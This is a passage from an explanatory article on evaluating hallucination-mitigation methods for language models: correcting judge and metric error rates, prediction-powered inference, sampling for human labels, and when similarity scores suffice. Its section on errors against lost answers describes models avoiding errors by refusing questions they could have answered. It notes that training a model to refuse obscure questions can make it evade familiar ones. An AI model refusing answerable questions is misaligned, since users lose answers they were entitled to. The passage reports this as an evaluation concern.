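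On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy did not differ detectably between the two models, and their true scores were only 0.3 points apart. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to detect a difference in the judge's errors is therefore not enough to justify using the same error rates for two systems whose scores are close.

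Godbole and Jia found a similar problem with a fact-checking model, Bespoke-7B. They measured its error rates on one system's output and used them to correct the hallucination rates of five others. They also chose a threshold that made the first system's estimated rate match the human labels, then applied it to the other five. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

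| Dataset | No correction | Rates from another system | Threshold from another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Borrowed rates made the estimates worse on three of the four datasets. The worst results came from borrowing the rates of the system with the fewest errors, which made too few unsupported claims to estimate how often the fact-checker misses them. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, borrowing that system's rates led to an average error of 65.6 points. Tuning the threshold worked better on all four datasets, but it requires a metric that returns a score. Godbole and Jia advise researchers who claim that one system hallucinates less than another to check the evaluator on output from both.

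### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, for example of protein structures. It takes the average of the automatic labels and subtracts their average error on the human-labelled sample:

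Estimate = automatic share in the large set − (automatic share − human share in the labelled sample)

Suppose the metric accepts 43.2% of 1,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same system, it accepts 86 and people accept 120, so its rate is 17 points too low. Adding 17 points to 43.2% gives an estimate of 60.2%. The method doesn't need the two acceptance rates and never divides by a small number. It also works for other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

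A poor metric can still add noise to the estimate, so *PPI++* (2023) weights the automatic labels by how well they predict the human ones. If the automatic labels don't predict the human labels at all, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the acceptance-rate correction in large samples. The next table shows 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the invented mitigation example with 1,000 automatic and 200 human labels per system. The calculation uses the paper's variance formulas and is based on the assumption that the samples from the two systems are independent.

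| Method | Baseline, true share 50% | Mitigated model, true share 60% | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.8 | ±9.7 |
| Acceptance-rate correction | ±4.8 | ±8.9 | ±10.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 | ±6.4 | ±7.8 |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 | ±5.4 | ±6.7 |

With 200 labels per system, the acceptance-rate correction gets the direction right but can't quite rule out a gain of zero, while PPI++ can rule it out. None of the methods could confirm a gain of three points, and halving a margin of error takes about four times as many labels of both kinds.

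How much this reduces the number of human judgments needed depends on how good the metric is. Chaganty and colleagues used a similar method to combine human judgments with automatic metrics, including ROUGE-L, and needed only 7% to 13% fewer human judgments. For individual answers from one of their systems, ROUGE-L's correlation with the human judgments was just 0.31. Disagreement between annotators also limited the reduction, so clearer instructions for annotators may help as much as a better metric.

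PPI++ does not correct every comparison either. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting both acceptance rates with their intervals, instead of picking the estimate that looks best, and making a weaker claim when the rates are close.

Checking detectors takes less labelling, because they all score the same answers and can share one human-labelled sample. The simplest check is to calculate each detector's AUROC from the human labels. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. A sample of that size is enough to detect a drop as large as perplexity's on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, but not to separate two detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.02.

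### Random samples and chosen samples

Researchers have to estimate rates from a random sample of answers. If they label only the answers on which ROUGE and a perfect judge disagree, ROUGE's true-acceptance rate appears to be 0%, whatever it is in the full data.

Some departures from random sampling are less harmful than others. Lee and colleagues show that the acceptance-rate correction still works if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set, as long as the metric's acceptance rates for correct and for wrong answers are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the shares differ. Choosing which answers to label by whether the metric accepted them breaks the condition for the correction, because it changes the acceptance rates in the labelled sample.

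A sample of disagreements is still the quickest way to find out why a metric fails. A rare type of error might appear once or twice in a random sample of 200, while a sample of disagreements could contain dozens of examples. Godbole and Jia similarly suggest testing fact-checking models on examples from across the whole range of word overlap with the source, because the models' errors depend on that overlap.

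High-scoring answers that people reject are also worth reading. In the data from Chaganty and colleagues, one question is when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. The stored answer, "37 to 41 weeks", is wrong. Two systems gave that answer and got a perfect ROUGE-L score.

### Errors against lost answers

Even perfect labels can't show that a mitigation method is useful if the model avoids errors by refusing questions it could have answered. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* recommends reporting accuracy both over all questions and over those the model attempted, plotting the error rate against the correct answers lost, and comparing methods at the same error rate.

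Suppose a model gives 70 correct and 30 false answers to 100 questions. With a mitigation method, it gives 55 correct and 15 false answers and refuses 30 questions. Accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, while accuracy on attempted questions rises from 70% to 79%. The method should be compared with the original model refusing its least confident answers until only 15 false ones remain. If the original model still gave 60 correct answers, the method would be worse than simply refusing low-confidence answers, but if it gave only 50, the method would be an improvement.

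In the paper's simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence separates correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would give up about 28% of them.

Researchers should identify refusals before applying a similarity metric, because these metrics score refusals inconsistently. The paper also advises testing the model on other tasks, since training it to refuse obscure questions can also make it evade familiar ones.

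### When a similarity score is enough

Matching text works well when the format leaves little room for different wording. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to name who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, in a list separated by commas. A program counted a name as correct if the last name and first initial matched a real author's, after allowing for accents and name order. The error score for each answer was the share of names, across the model's list and the real one, that appeared in only one of them.

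In 96.9% of cases, this score was within 0.1 of an LLM's grade. The rule would accept Jane Smith for John Smith, but such mistakes are too small to explain the main finding. The error score exceeded 0.98 for the least cited papers and fell to between 0.17 and 0.36, depending on the model, for the most cited. However, the prompt did not let the models say they didn't know, so the results may overstate how often a chatbot would invent authors in normal use.

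A similarity score can also be good enough for freer answers if the references cover the acceptable answers, all systems write at similar length and in a similar style, and the measured difference between systems is large. The difference needed depends on how much the score's acceptance rates could vary between systems. If 60% of a system's answers are correct, and the score accepts its correct answers ten percentage points less often than its rival's, the system's measured share of correct answers falls by six points. An error of that size could create or hide a three-point gain, but it could not by itself produce a 20-point gain.
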